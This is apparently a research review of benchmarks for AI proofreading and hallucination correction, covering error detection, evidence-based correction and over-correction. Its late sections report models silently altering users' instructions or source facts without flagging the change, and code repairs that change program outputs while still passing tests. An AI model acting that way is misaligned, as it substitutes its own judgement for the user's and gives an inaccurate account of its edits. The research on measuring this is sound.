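The quality of the corrections is harder to judge. *MedGuards* points out that a correction with "hepatitis A" where the reference has "Schistosoma mansoni", a parasitic worm, still scores well on similarity because nearly all the other words match. The paper therefore adds a score that also checks for key medical terms. The system scored 0.55 on this measure and between 0.70 and 0.73 on the ordinary similarity measures.

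Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended MEDEC's five error types to ten in *MedErrBench* and added cases in Arabic and Chinese. They judged that 91% of their English cases require a reader to combine several clinical clues. Most of those cases come from the same collection of exam questions as MEDEC's, so the same is probably true of much of MEDEC. Of the Arabic cases, 61% require only recalling a fact. Correcting a medical error can therefore require reasoning or memory, and a single benchmark score doesn't separate the two.

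### CLFEC: language and facts in the same paragraph

CLFEC allows a more direct comparison because it puts language errors and factual errors into the same kind of text. Kai and colleagues inserted at most one factual error in each paragraph, such as a wrong name, date or amount or an outdated rule, and about one language error per 150 characters. The average paragraph has 466 characters. The model returns each faulty passage with a corrected version and is instructed to change as little as possible.

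The tested models are Chinese, and the newest date from late 2025 and early 2026. Without web access, they detected the following shares of the errors.

| Model | Wrong words | Punctuation | Grammar | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 73% | 57% | 48% | 35% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75% | 60% | 47% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 59% | 47% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63% | 41% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41% | 23% | 16% | 5% |

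Every model did worst on factual errors, which were also hard to correct. In paragraphs whose only planted error was factual, GLM-4.7 corrected 38% of the errors, and only 24% of its edits were right. The three commercial proofreading products in the study detected between 47% and 69% of the wrong words but no more than 11% of the factual errors.

Careless reading can't explain the whole difference, since the same models found most of the wrong words. Some of the correct facts were unavailable to the models. For example, one paragraph quotes a decision of 28 October 2025 that amended China's cybersecurity law, and gives the maximum fine for one offence as 300,000 yuan instead of 500,000. Nothing in the paragraph contradicts the wrong figure, and a model whose training ended before that date can't have learned the correct one.

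In other cases, models stopped correcting too early. One medical text contained a diagnosis that was both wrong and misspelt. Models corrected the spelling to "urethritis" but kept the diagnosis, although the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Kai and colleagues call this a masking effect, in which a model that has fixed the surface errors in a phrase tends to leave its content unchanged.

Web search helped the models detect factual errors but made little difference to their detection of wrong words. With a search tool, GLM-4.7 detected 72% of the factual errors, up from 35%, while its rate for wrong words rose from 73% to 76%. The obvious explanation is that search supplied information the model lacked, but the model also had to pick out up to three claims to check before searching, and that step alone may have focused it on the facts. Having the model list the claims without giving it any search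 results would be a useful control.

### ErrataBench and find-and-replace editing

In ErrataBench, the model edits text by issuing commands. For the bridge passage, it could issue two find-and-replace commands, one to replace "the road across" with "the railway across" and one to replace "Aberdeen" with "Edinburgh". A program applies these commands and leaves everything else unchanged. A model that reproduces the whole passage has to copy 27 correct words as well as change two, and in a long article it has thousands of chances to alter something by accident.

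A find-and-replace edit fails if its search text doesn't occur in the passage. It also fails if the text occurs more than once, because the edit doesn't specify which instance to change. For example, "road" would be ambiguous in an article that mentions five roads. Kai and colleagues met this problem in one of their systems and gave the model a tool that rejects an edit if the search text is missing, appears several times or would stay the same. The tool returns an explanation so that the model can try again.

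The format doesn't guarantee small edits either, since a model can search for a whole sentence and replace all of it, or use ErrataBench's command for replacing an entire paragraph. Revise therefore measures how concisely each model edits by reporting the number of errors it fixes per 100 characters of commands.

Revise built ErrataBench by having one model plant small errors in real texts and another review them. Revise's published figures for costs and repairs imply about five errors per 1,000 words. The tested model receives up to 2,000 words at a time, is instructed to proofread carefully and preserve the meaning, and has three turns to edit. It isn't told how many errors there are or what kind. If an edit restores the original wording, the program counts it as a fix. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether the alternative is also correct, which avoids the main weakness of exact-match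 scoring.

An error that the model leaves alone counts as missed, and a wrong repair counts as a bad fix. *The best AI model for proofreading (we tested them all)* (Sapek, 2026) gives results for 54 models as of 13 November 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, fixing 96.5% of the errors and missing 2.3%, with bad fixes making up the remaining 1.2%. GPT-6 Astra fixed 96.1% and Claude Opus 5 fixed 95.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious, fixing 94.7%, missing 4.9% and making bad fixes in only 0.4% of cases. Sapek is the founder of Revise, which gains if readers trust AI proofreading but has less reason to favour one model over another, because its editor gives access to models from several companies.

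These scores are far above those on the other benchmarks, only partly because the models are newer. ErrataBench's list of errors includes typing slips, confused homophones, wrong tenses, misplaced modifiers and awkward phrasing. It has no category for false names, dates or numbers, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing the facts needed to correct them.

The models' failures were mostly errors they left unchanged, which made up about two-thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and over 90% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The models may have left some of these alone deliberately. Across all the models, the success rate was about 92% for spelling and word forms but 82% for meaning, flow and style, where a model may reasonably keep an awkward phrase.

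How much a model reasons before it edits can also matter a great deal. Claude Opus 5 fixed 95.7% of the errors with a little reasoning and 86.5% with none. Its knowledge of English was the same both times, so the difference must come from how it read the text or used the tools. More reasoning isn't always better, though. Several older Claude models did best with none, and Revise warns that models set to reason at length tend to lose track in long passages when they have few turns to edit them.

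### Missing knowledge and missed errors

ReFACT tests locating and correcting errors separately, so its results give minimum figures for the two causes of failure. GPT-4o located the swapped terms in 47% of the answers and restored the originals in 28%, so in at least 19% it found the wrong term but couldn't supply the original. For Gemma-3-27B, the minimum is 22%. These are failures of knowledge, except where exact-match scoring rejected a good synonym.

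GPT-4o-mini shows the reverse. It restored 21% of the terms but located only 7%, so in at least 14% of the answers it corrected an error that the researchers had marked but that it hadn't found unaided. This suggests that it failed to notice errors it could correct, though the strict scoring of marks probably exaggerates that failure. On average, its marks had an overlap score of 0.20 with the true error, far more than a hit rate of 7% would suggest, so it must often have marked part of the right phrase or too much around it. The researchers' mark is also a strong hint, because a model told that "your RNA" is wrong can guess "your DNA" without having been sure of the fact.

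Negations are harder to classify. Reversing a marked negation takes no scientific knowledge, so a model that leaves one in place has failed to notice the error. But to notice that a fluent, consistent statement is false, a model has to know the truth. Lack of knowledge can therefore cause a model to miss these errors, as well as a swapped name or figure that nothing else in the text contradicts. A failure to notice can be separated from a lack of knowledge only when the model already has the knowledge, as it does with spelling and grammar, or when the text supplies the clue, as with the misspelt diagnosis in CLFEC.

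On that basis, missing knowledge probably explains most of the factual errors that models overlooked in CLFEC, and inattention probably explains most of the errors they left uncorrected in ErrataBench. In MEDEC, o1-preview and GPT-5 mainly had trouble telling real errors from acceptable choices.

Asking the model about each fact directly, as well as giving it the corrupted text, would separate the causes more clearly. MEDEC's exam cases suit this test because each planted error is a wrong answer to an existing exam question. A researcher could ask a model the question, then give it the corrupted case, and count how often it answers correctly but misses the error.

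## Correcting a text against evidence

Evidence can supply the facts that a model lacks. If a model receives the corrupted bridge passage along with a history of the Forth Bridge, it has to find the sentence in the history that bears on "road", recognise the conflict and replace the word. It doesn't have to know beforehand that the bridge carries trains.

*FastDC* (2026), a method for speeding up correction, includes an example in which a model's answer gives 1997 as the year a museum opened, but a retrieved passage gives 1998. As the editor writes the corrected sentence, FastDC keeps proposing the next few words of the old one. The editor accepts "in", writes "1998" instead of "1997", and later accepts "central Rome" unchanged. Santra and colleagues' system first marks the doubtful words and blanks them out, then retrieves similar sentences from a reference collection and has a language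 model fill the gap.

The standard for a correct repair depends on where the evidence comes from. If the user supplies a document, the repair should be faithful to it. A corrector that runs its own search aims for factuality, but it can only check agreement with the pages it finds. A search about the bridge might return a page on the road bridge of 1964, which would seem to confirm "road". *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* warns that correctors with a single search channel are vulnerable to that channel's biases and gaps.

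### How often a flagged conflict is real

Before changing a claim, a corrector has to decide whether the evidence contradicts it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* measures how often that decision is right. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each one with five retrieved passages. The researchers audited all 606 flags from this first check, including repeats across runs and search settings. Of the flagged claims, 284 (47%) were real errors, 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the remaining 87 were either correct according to another source or followed a different edition.

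A stronger model would not have removed the problem. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims with the same passages, it also rejected 113 of the 235 correct ones. Better retrieval helped a little. Limiting the search to the relevant section of the relevant guideline and storing each recommendation separately raised the share of flags that were real errors from 44.7% to 50.6%.

GPT-4.1-mini also missed many errors. A doctor reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. The results imply that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, more than the 284 errors it caught. That estimate is rough, with a 95% range of 95 to 963, but another result supports it. A single run found only 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit confirmed, while three runs together found 71% to 80%.

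### How FactCorrector works

*FactCorrector* tries to make this comparison more reliable by weighing all the retrieved passages together. It works in seven steps.

1. *Split.* A language model divides the answer into atomic claims and replaces pronouns with names. "It carries the road" becomes "The Forth Bridge carries the road".
2. *Search.* A model writes a Google query for each claim. The system keeps the top three results, with up to 4,000 characters of text from each page.
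3. *Build a graph.* Each claim and each passage becomes a point in a graph. A model judges whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and the system draws a link with the probability of that relation. It also links passages that support or contradict each other.
4. *Calculate.* Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts much higher, for example at 0.99. The system combines these values with the links. A claim that ends above 0.5 counts as true and one that ends below 0.5 as false. A claim that stays at exactly 0.5, for example because no passage bears on it, counts as unverified.
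5. *Give feedback.* The system lists the false claims with the passages linked to them, followed by the unverified claims.
6. *Rewrite.* A model corrects the false claims and removes unverified ones that the evidence can't settle.
7. *Stop or repeat.* The system scores the new answer by its *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. If the score has risen, it keeps the new answer and repeats the process until the score reaches a set threshold. If the score hasn't risen, it keeps the previous answer and stops.

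The graph helps when sources disagree. Suppose a search on "The Forth Bridge carries the road" returns two pages about the railway bridge and one about the road bridge. The two railway pages contradict both the claim and the road page, so the road page counts for less. RAC, another system, corrects each claim using only the documents retrieved for that claim. Neither approach would help if the search returned only pages about the road bridge.

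Building the graph takes many model calls. An answer with eight claims and 24 different passages needs 192 comparisons between claims and passages, before any comparisons between passages.

The instructions for the rewriting step also conflict with the goal of minimal editing. They tell the model not to copy the original answer, so a model that only changed "road" to "railway" would violate them. They also tell it to report disagreements in the evidence. In one worked example, the answer states that George has three siblings, and the source reads "three siblings: Michael, Sarah, Emily, and David". The sample correction is "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings." This accurately reports the inconsistency in the source but doesn't resolve how many siblings George has.

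### Results on VELI5

*FactCorrector* also introduces VELI5, a benchmark of 17,522 items from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the items contain the forum's top-voted answer, and the other half contain a deliberately false answer written by a language model.

The researchers tested four models on 200 VELI5 items and on 183 biographies written by ChatGPT. They compared the full system with two plain prompts. With the first, the model rewrites the answer from memory. With the second, the model receives search results for the question and an instruction to ignore its own knowledge. The table gives factual precision.

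| Texts | Model | Before | Rewrite from memory | Rewrite from search results | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELI5 | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| VELI5 | Mixtral-8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| VELI5 | Granite-4.0 small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| VELI5 | gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Biographies | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
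| Biographies | Mixtral-8x22B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Biographies | Granite-4.0 small | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The rise from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama is weak support for using evidence, because Llama reached 0.95 from memory alone. The paper suggests that the models may have seen similar Reddit content in training. Evidence made a much bigger difference on the biographies, which depend on specific facts about individuals. Rewriting them from memory lowered gpt-oss-120b's precision from 0.56 to 0.33, while a plain prompt with search results raised it to 0.79, slightly more than the full system did.

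The paper states that FactCorrector significantly outperforms all its rivals, but only 25 of the 48 comparisons in its table of significance tests have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. On VELI5, only two of the eight comparisons with the two plain prompts meet that threshold.

The scoring also favours FactCorrector. The same language model corrects the answers and runs the checker that scores them, and the evidence for both steps comes from Google. The stop rule keeps a rewrite only if this checker scores it higher, so the system optimises the measure that the paper reports. A gain in precision therefore shows that an answer agrees better with the system's own checker, which may make the same errors in interpreting the evidence during correction and scoring.

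### An answer key that FactCorrector wrote

VELI5's reference answers have a more basic weakness because, in both halves of the dataset, they come from *FactCorrector* itself. A model wrote each false answer from scratch, so there is no correct original to restore. The voted answers come from Reddit users and may contain errors.

One question is what a rainbow would look like if sunlight were polarised, meaning that its waves all vibrated in one direction. The false answer claims in three sentences that no rainbow would form. The reference correction is ten sentences long and repeatedly states that polarisation doesn't prevent a rainbow, but it describes the result only by saying that "its appearance might change". Its F1 score is 0.97. Another question is how Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous, and the false answer claims that he used his real name. The reference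 correction replies directly, in four sentences, that he used a pseudonym, but it scores only 0.32. This version of F1 rises with the number of supported claims as well as their share, which gives long answers an advantage.

In the evaluation mentioned earlier, human annotators checked 30 of FactCorrector's corrections. Before correction, the answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims and left 26.4% uncorrected or badly corrected. It preserved 60.9% of the right claims and dropped 27.7%. On average, it corrected about 1.6 claims per answer and dropped about 1.2 right ones. The annotators judged the corrections against evidence supplied with each item, so they could have approved a correction that matched a misleading page.

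These numbers are small, but they rule out using the VELI5 references as a strict answer key. A model that corrected a text better than FactCorrector could score worse because its correction differed from FactCorrector's.

### CONFLICTS: true claims with misleading evidence

The paper's clean control, CONFLICTS, avoids this problem because its right answers are known. It has 100 single claims assumed to be true, each paired with one passage that supports it and one that contradicts it. A DeepSeek model judged whether each "corrected" claim kept its original meaning.

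| Model | FactCorrector | RAC | Rewrite from search results | Rewrite from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 87% | 87% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| Granite-4.0 small | 78% | 73% | 13% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66% | 89% | 19% | 37% |
| Granite-4.0 tiny | 97% | 84% | 29% | 40% |

The paper's main results cover the first three models. With these, prompting with retrieved text kept the meaning in 6% to 13% of cases, compared with 60% to 87% for FactCorrector. The appendix adds the other two models. Averaged over all five, RAC did slightly better than FactCorrector, at 82% compared with 78%.

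Models that rewrote from memory were given no evidence and still changed the meaning most of the time, so misleading evidence can't be the main reason the plain prompts failed. Under both prompts, the model must give a corrected answer and must not copy the original, so it breaks its instructions if it returns a true claim unchanged. FactCorrector's rewriting prompt has the same rule, but the system checks the claim first and rewrites it only if the score is too low.

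This initial check seems to account for nearly all of FactCorrector's success, judging by the word-overlap scores. With Mixtral, FactCorrector kept the meaning of 87% of the claims and scored 0.87 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and is 1 for identical texts. The two figures are within two points of each other for every model, most likely because the system returned a claim word for word when the check passed and changed its meaning when the check failed. RAC also kept the meaning of 87% of the claims with Mixtral, but its BLEU score was 0.23, so it must have reworded many claims without changing their meaning.

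### HADTest: type, location and correction in one pass

*HAD* replaces the long series of model calls with a single call that also identifies the type of error. In one example, an answer lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as pre-trained language models, although TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. HAD labels this an error of factual recall, marks "TF-IDF" and replaces it with "RoBERTa".

The test set, HADTest, has 2,248 items, half of them correct. The items come from 13 kinds of task, including summaries, dialogue, maths problems and poems. GPT-4o inserted 11 types of error into correct outputs. For seven types, the evidence is the instruction, the source text or the answer itself, as when a summary contradicts its document. The other four concern facts about the world. Two annotators checked each inserted error, and only 66% of the initial batch passed without changes.

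| Model | Errors detected (accuracy) | Wrong words located (F1) | Correction (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAD-14B | 89.1 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 57.8 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| FAVA | 59.4 | 36.6 | 66.3 |

FAVA was the worst at locating the wrong words but had the second-best correction score. This is probably because the score compares the words of the returned text with those of the reference, and most of the words were right before any correction. The paper doesn't report a score for returning the text unchanged, which would show how much of FAVA's 66.3 came from its corrections.

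HAD can also receive the five most relevant Wikipedia passages along with the text. This raised its F1 score for recognising invented things from 81.5 to 98.0, and its score for wrong connections between facts from 26.9 to 52.2. Its score for single wrong facts, the type closest to "Aberdeen", rose only from 35.9 to 37.8, though there were only 66 items of this type. The small gain may be because HAD searches with the whole task and answer as one query, so it can find passages on the right topic that don't mention the wrong detail, whereas FactCorrector searches for each claim separately. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

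A human annotator judged 96 of 110 HAD corrections acceptable (87%) and found only one that changed more than it should have. The sample included only cases in which HAD had identified the type of error correctly, so the figures don't measure the quality of its edits when it gets the type wrong. HAD can also correct only one wrong stretch of text per answer. It could correct "road" or "Aberdeen" in the bridge passage, but to correct both, it would need the passage to be split up.

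### FRED: errors in financial answers

*FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) tested correction on answers to questions about company finances, each paired with the text or table it should follow. The researchers, who work for Pegasi AI, planted errors in the answers using tags, as FAVA's builders did. In one answer, about the interest a Louisiana power company paid on its bonds, they changed the bonds' due date from September 2018 to August 2008 and added a sentence claiming that the money had funded confidential environmental projects. The corrector has to restore the date and tag the added sentence as unverifiable, since the source contains nothing to replace it with.

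Financial evidence is harder to use than a sentence that states the right year, because many of the questions require calculations in several steps and the correct number may not appear in the source. GPT-4.1 mini's edits raised the share of Wikipedia-based texts that a GPT-4 Turbo judge rated factually correct from 34.4% to 66.9%. On the financial answers, the share rated correct stayed at 40.1%.

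Tan and colleagues trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 36,000 examples and compared it with OpenAI's o3. Phi-4 was better at detecting whether a financial answer contained an error, with an F1 score of 97.5 against 90.3 for o3. One judge rated Phi-4's edits about as good as o3's, and the other two rated them worse.

| Judge | Unedited answers | Edited by Phi-4 | Edited by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
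| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.1 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| o3-mini | 40.4 | 84.6 | 94.5 |
| Llama Scout | 43.8 | 86.0 | 90.4 |

The o3-mini judge may favour o3, a larger model from the same family, but Llama Scout, from a different company, also preferred o3's edits. The paper wrongly describes o3 as another name for GPT-4o, so it is not entirely clear which model the researchers tested.

FRED also has no measure of preservation, so the results don't show whether Phi-4 or o3 removed correct information along with the errors.

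### HCMBench and Vectara's corrector

Vectara's *HCMBench* does monitor how much of the text changes. It is a free toolkit for testing correctors on summaries and other answers written from supplied documents. It combines four existing datasets: RAGTruth, FaithBench, FavaBench and FACTS Grounding. The corrector receives the source and the answer, and returns an edited answer. The toolkit can then split the edited answer into sentences or atomic claims and have several automatic judges compare them with the source.

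To check for drift, the toolkit calculates ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, between the answer before and after editing. Like edit distance, ROUGE doesn't measure whether the edits changed the words that were incorrect. The toolkit also includes an "identity" corrector that changes nothing, which gives a useful baseline score for unedited answers.

Vectara reports that both versions of the corrector it sells beat the identity baseline by a wide margin. The result comes from a majority vote of three judges, one of which is Vectara's own hallucination detector. The other two come from outside the company, but Vectara chose the judges and the datasets. The published comparison includes no competing corrector, so it shows only that Vectara's product does better than no editing.

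Vectara has been more open about where an earlier version of its corrector failed. Its *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes summaries in which a small model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, added material that wasn't in the source. One source contains only the title, director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A*. Falcon's summary invented a plot in which a student, after a break-up, looks for love on a dating website. The corrector deleted the break-up and kept the dating website. Vectara explains that it built the corrector to make small changes, so it tends not to delete large parts of a text.

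Another source gives only the name, birth date and profession of the actress Angela Bassett. Falcon's summary credits her with *Black Panther*, in which she appeared, and *A Star Is Born*, in which she didn't. The corrector removed both films and added her birth date from the source. This is correct under the faithfulness standard, because the source mentions neither film. But removing only *A Star Is Born* would have been more useful to a reader who wanted to know what Bassett is famous for.

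### Small trained editors and prompted general models

HAD-14B and Phi-4 are small models trained to correct errors, while GPT-4o and o3 are general models that received only instructions and, in HADTest, two examples. In these tests, the small models were consistently better at detecting errors but not at correcting them. The scores in the table are comparable only within a row and a column. For the two FRED tests, the correction scores come from the Llama Scout judge.

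| Test | Trained editor | Prompted model | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADTest | HAD-14B | GPT-4o | 89.1 against 63.1 | 78.0 against 62.9 |
| FRED, financial answers | Phi-4 | o3 | 97.5 against 90.3 | 86.0 against 90.4 |
| FRED, Wikipedia-based texts | Phi-4 | o3 | 92.1 against 89.7 | 82.4 against 89.9 |

The trained editors had an advantage because they were trained on errors inserted by the same method as those in the test. On datasets built by other researchers, HAD-14B's lead over GPT-4o mostly shrank or disappeared. On one question-answering test, HAD-14B detected errors with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for GPT-4o, and on a test of general answers it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o.

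*FactCorrector* shows the same limit more clearly. The researchers trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights for an existing model, on the VELI5 corrections. The adapter needs one model call per answer. They measured relative gain in precision, which is the change in score divided by the average of the scores before and after. With Llama as the scorer, the adapter's gain on VELI5 was 0.25, close to the full system's 0.27. On the biographies, which the adapter hadn't trained on, its gain was 0.01, compared with 0.44 for the full system. The adapter receives no retrieved evidence, and a small model is unlikely to have memorised the lives of many obscure people.

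Training can also teach an editor to remove too much. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts the trained editor EFEC with RARR, which prompts a general model. With the same evidence, RARR kept the intent of 90% of the answers, far more than EFEC did. EFEC was trained on single claims, which have little surrounding text to preserve.

Better prompts can improve a general model without any training. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) prompts the model to plan how to check a text, carry out the plan, give a verdict and revise the text using its own analysis. With GPT-3.5, an old model, this removed 72.5% of the hallucinations in question answering, according to an automatic judge. But only 25.5% of the hallucinated answers were then close enough to the reference to count as successful revisions. For summaries, where the prompt includes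 the source document, the two figures were 59.5% and 59.0%.

The scoring could explain this result, as could the model's access to the correct information in the source document. Zhao and Zhang count a revision as successful if its BERTScore against the reference exceeds 0.85, a level that answers with reversed facts also passed in *ReFACT*. A long summary with one wrong name could easily pass too, since it has more correct words to raise its score than a short answer does.

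Their detection results are stronger evidence because they use human labels. In question answering, the step-by-step method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59.3% to 66.5% without background knowledge and from 65.3% to 82.3% with it. Background knowledge therefore added 6 points when GPT-3.5 gave an immediate verdict, compared with 15.8 points when it first had to work out what to compare.

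## When models change what was already right

Over-correction, a change to text that was already right, takes several forms. The bridge passage can illustrate each of them.

- *Rewording.* "Was designed by" becomes "is the work of".
- *Added material.* The model adds a sentence about the bridge's length.
- *A changed true fact.* The opening year, 1890, becomes 1889.
- *A silent repair.* A teacher asks for a summary of a pupil's essay, which places the bridge west of Aberdeen. The summary places it west of Edinburgh and doesn't mention the change.

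Rewording and true additions introduce no errors, but someone still has to check the new words. Changing the year makes a true text false. Silently changing "Aberdeen" to "Edinburgh" makes the statement about the bridge true, but it misrepresents what the pupil wrote and hides the mistake from the teacher. The same change would earn full marks in a correction benchmark, so whether it counts as over-correction depends on what the user asked for.

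*FactCorrector* lost some correct claims, and models given plain prompts altered most of the true claims in CONFLICTS. But these models had at least been told to correct something.

### Restoring a fact against the source

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, measured how often models correct a text without being asked. They used two methods to replace names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. In the first, a language model proposed a plausible alternative of the same type and similar length. In the second, a program added random noise to BERT's numerical representation of the name and chose the word in BERT's vocabulary closest to the result.

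Eight models then summarised the altered texts, rephrased them or answered questions about them. The researchers counted an output as a silent repair if it contained the original name and not the altered one.

The table gives the results for summaries. The paper reports repairs as a share of all altered names, but a summary leaves out most of the names in a text. The "mentioned" columns, calculated from the paper's figures, cover only the names that appeared in the summary in either version.

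| Model | Plausible names restored, of all | Of those mentioned | Noise-based names restored, of all | Of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 12% | 5.9% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 10% | 5.4% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 8% | 2.8% | 19% |
| o1 | 1.9% | 10% | 3.9% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 3.5% | 14% | 7.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 6% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 6% | 2.8% | 13% |
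| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.5% | 5% | 1.9% | 6% |

The low rates in the paper therefore understate the problem. When GPT-4o mentioned an altered name, it silently restored the original in about a tenth of cases with plausible replacements and about a third of cases with noise-based ones. The noise-based method reduces a name of several words to a single word, so some replacements probably looked like damaged text that a model would tend to fix. The plausible replacements are closer to the errors in correction benchmarks.

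Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviour gets worse with scale, because larger models have more factual knowledge that can conflict with the text. The noise-based results mostly fit this. GPT-4o made more repairs than GPT-4o-mini, and larger Llama models made more than smaller ones. With plausible names, however, the three Llama models hardly differed. o4-mini also made more repairs than the larger o1 with both methods.

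A name's position also seemed to matter a great deal. With noise-based replacements, GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names in the first quarter of a text and only 1.0% of those in the last quarter. But its summaries also mentioned far more of the early names. Among the names it mentioned, it restored 41% of those in the first quarter and 21% of those in the last, which reduces the difference from twelvefold to twofold.

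Some of these repairs may not have come from the model's own knowledge. The paper leaves it unclear whether the researchers altered every mention of a name or only the first. If they altered only the first, a model could have copied the right name from later in the text. When they excluded names that occurred more than once, GPT-4o's repair rate for plausible replacements in the first quarter of the text fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. The paper treats this as confirmation because early names still had the highest rate, but the drop suggests that repeated names account for much of the effect.

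In another test, the model had to choose between the original name and the altered one to answer a question about the text. GPT-4o followed the text 67% of the time with plausible names and 54% with noise-based ones. The original name was always option A, so a preference for the first option could have affected these results.

Sometimes a model included both names. In the paper's example, the text calls Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain, and the summary states that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest. Such a summary still departs from the text, but a reader can see that something has changed. Li and colleagues count these cases separately.

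These models are from 2024 and 2025. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 current models on a related behaviour. Each received 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. A model failed if it weakened or altered the user's instructions without flagging the change.

Claude Opus 5.5 changed what was already right in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with a high of 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon. AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes over several turns, and 75.4% of these challenges led to an admission that the model had substituted its own judgement.

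These requests asked the models to follow instructions, not to preserve a text, and many of the changes may have reflected caution rather than factual knowledge. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the more restrained proofreaders in ErrataBench. A model's restraint in proofreading is evidently a weak predictor of how faithfully it will carry out other writing tasks.

### Rewriting more than the error requires

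To show that a model changed too much, a researcher has to know how small the change could have been. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark of computer code for which this is known. They took 400 short programs that passed their tests, planted one fault in 232 and two in the other 168, and kept only faults that made a test fail. Undoing the planted changes is the smallest known repair, and in half of the programs it means replacing a single word or symbol. Their measure, excess edit distance, subtracts the necessary edits from the ones a model made.

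Fixing the planted fault in one program requires changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

Anyone reviewing the repair would have to read all 60 lines. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs and nearly always found the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review.

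The researchers also classified 530 of the largest unnecessary rewrites from five leading models. About 64% added checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again instead of repairing the existing solution, and 35% changed the program's outputs or side effects. These changes resemble the added material, rewording and changed facts in over-corrected prose. The changes to outputs or side effects are the most worrying, because all of those programs still passed their tests.

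The models made smaller edits when the prompt asked them to keep as much of the original code as possible. The average excess edit distance across 50 combinations of model and settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the edits weren't smaller because the models left more faults in place. GPT-5.5's distance with high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed.

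More reasoning helped some models and not others. Among models of one family, larger ones repaired more programs but didn't consistently make smaller edits.

This experiment doesn't test hallucination correction. The models were told that each program contained a fault, and tests showed whether they had fixed it. Every program was faulty, so the results don't show how often a model breaks one that already works. But the method is the same as in a benchmark with planted factual errors, and the results show that a model can fix the planted error and still rewrite far too much. They also show that asking for smaller edits need not reduce the number of faults fixed. That may not hold as well for facts, where the right answer may be missing from both the text and the model's memory.

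### Damage that builds up over many edits

Slight damage from each edit matters more when a model edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The editing tasks come in pairs, with the second undoing the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single ledger in date order. If the model does both perfectly, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write a reference answer for the intermediate files. The researchers chained ten pairs, for a total of 20 interactions, and ran each as a new session.

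A separate program for each field compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. It ignores a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg of butter but lowers the score for a change from 200 g to 800 g.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
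| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 89.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models, all current in April 2026, lost an average of 25% of the content, and the 19 models tested lost an average of 50%. These percentages come from weighted scores, so they don't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Most of the damage came from single rounds in which a document lost at least ten points, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no such round. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly kept it but made it wrong, which is harder for a user to notice.

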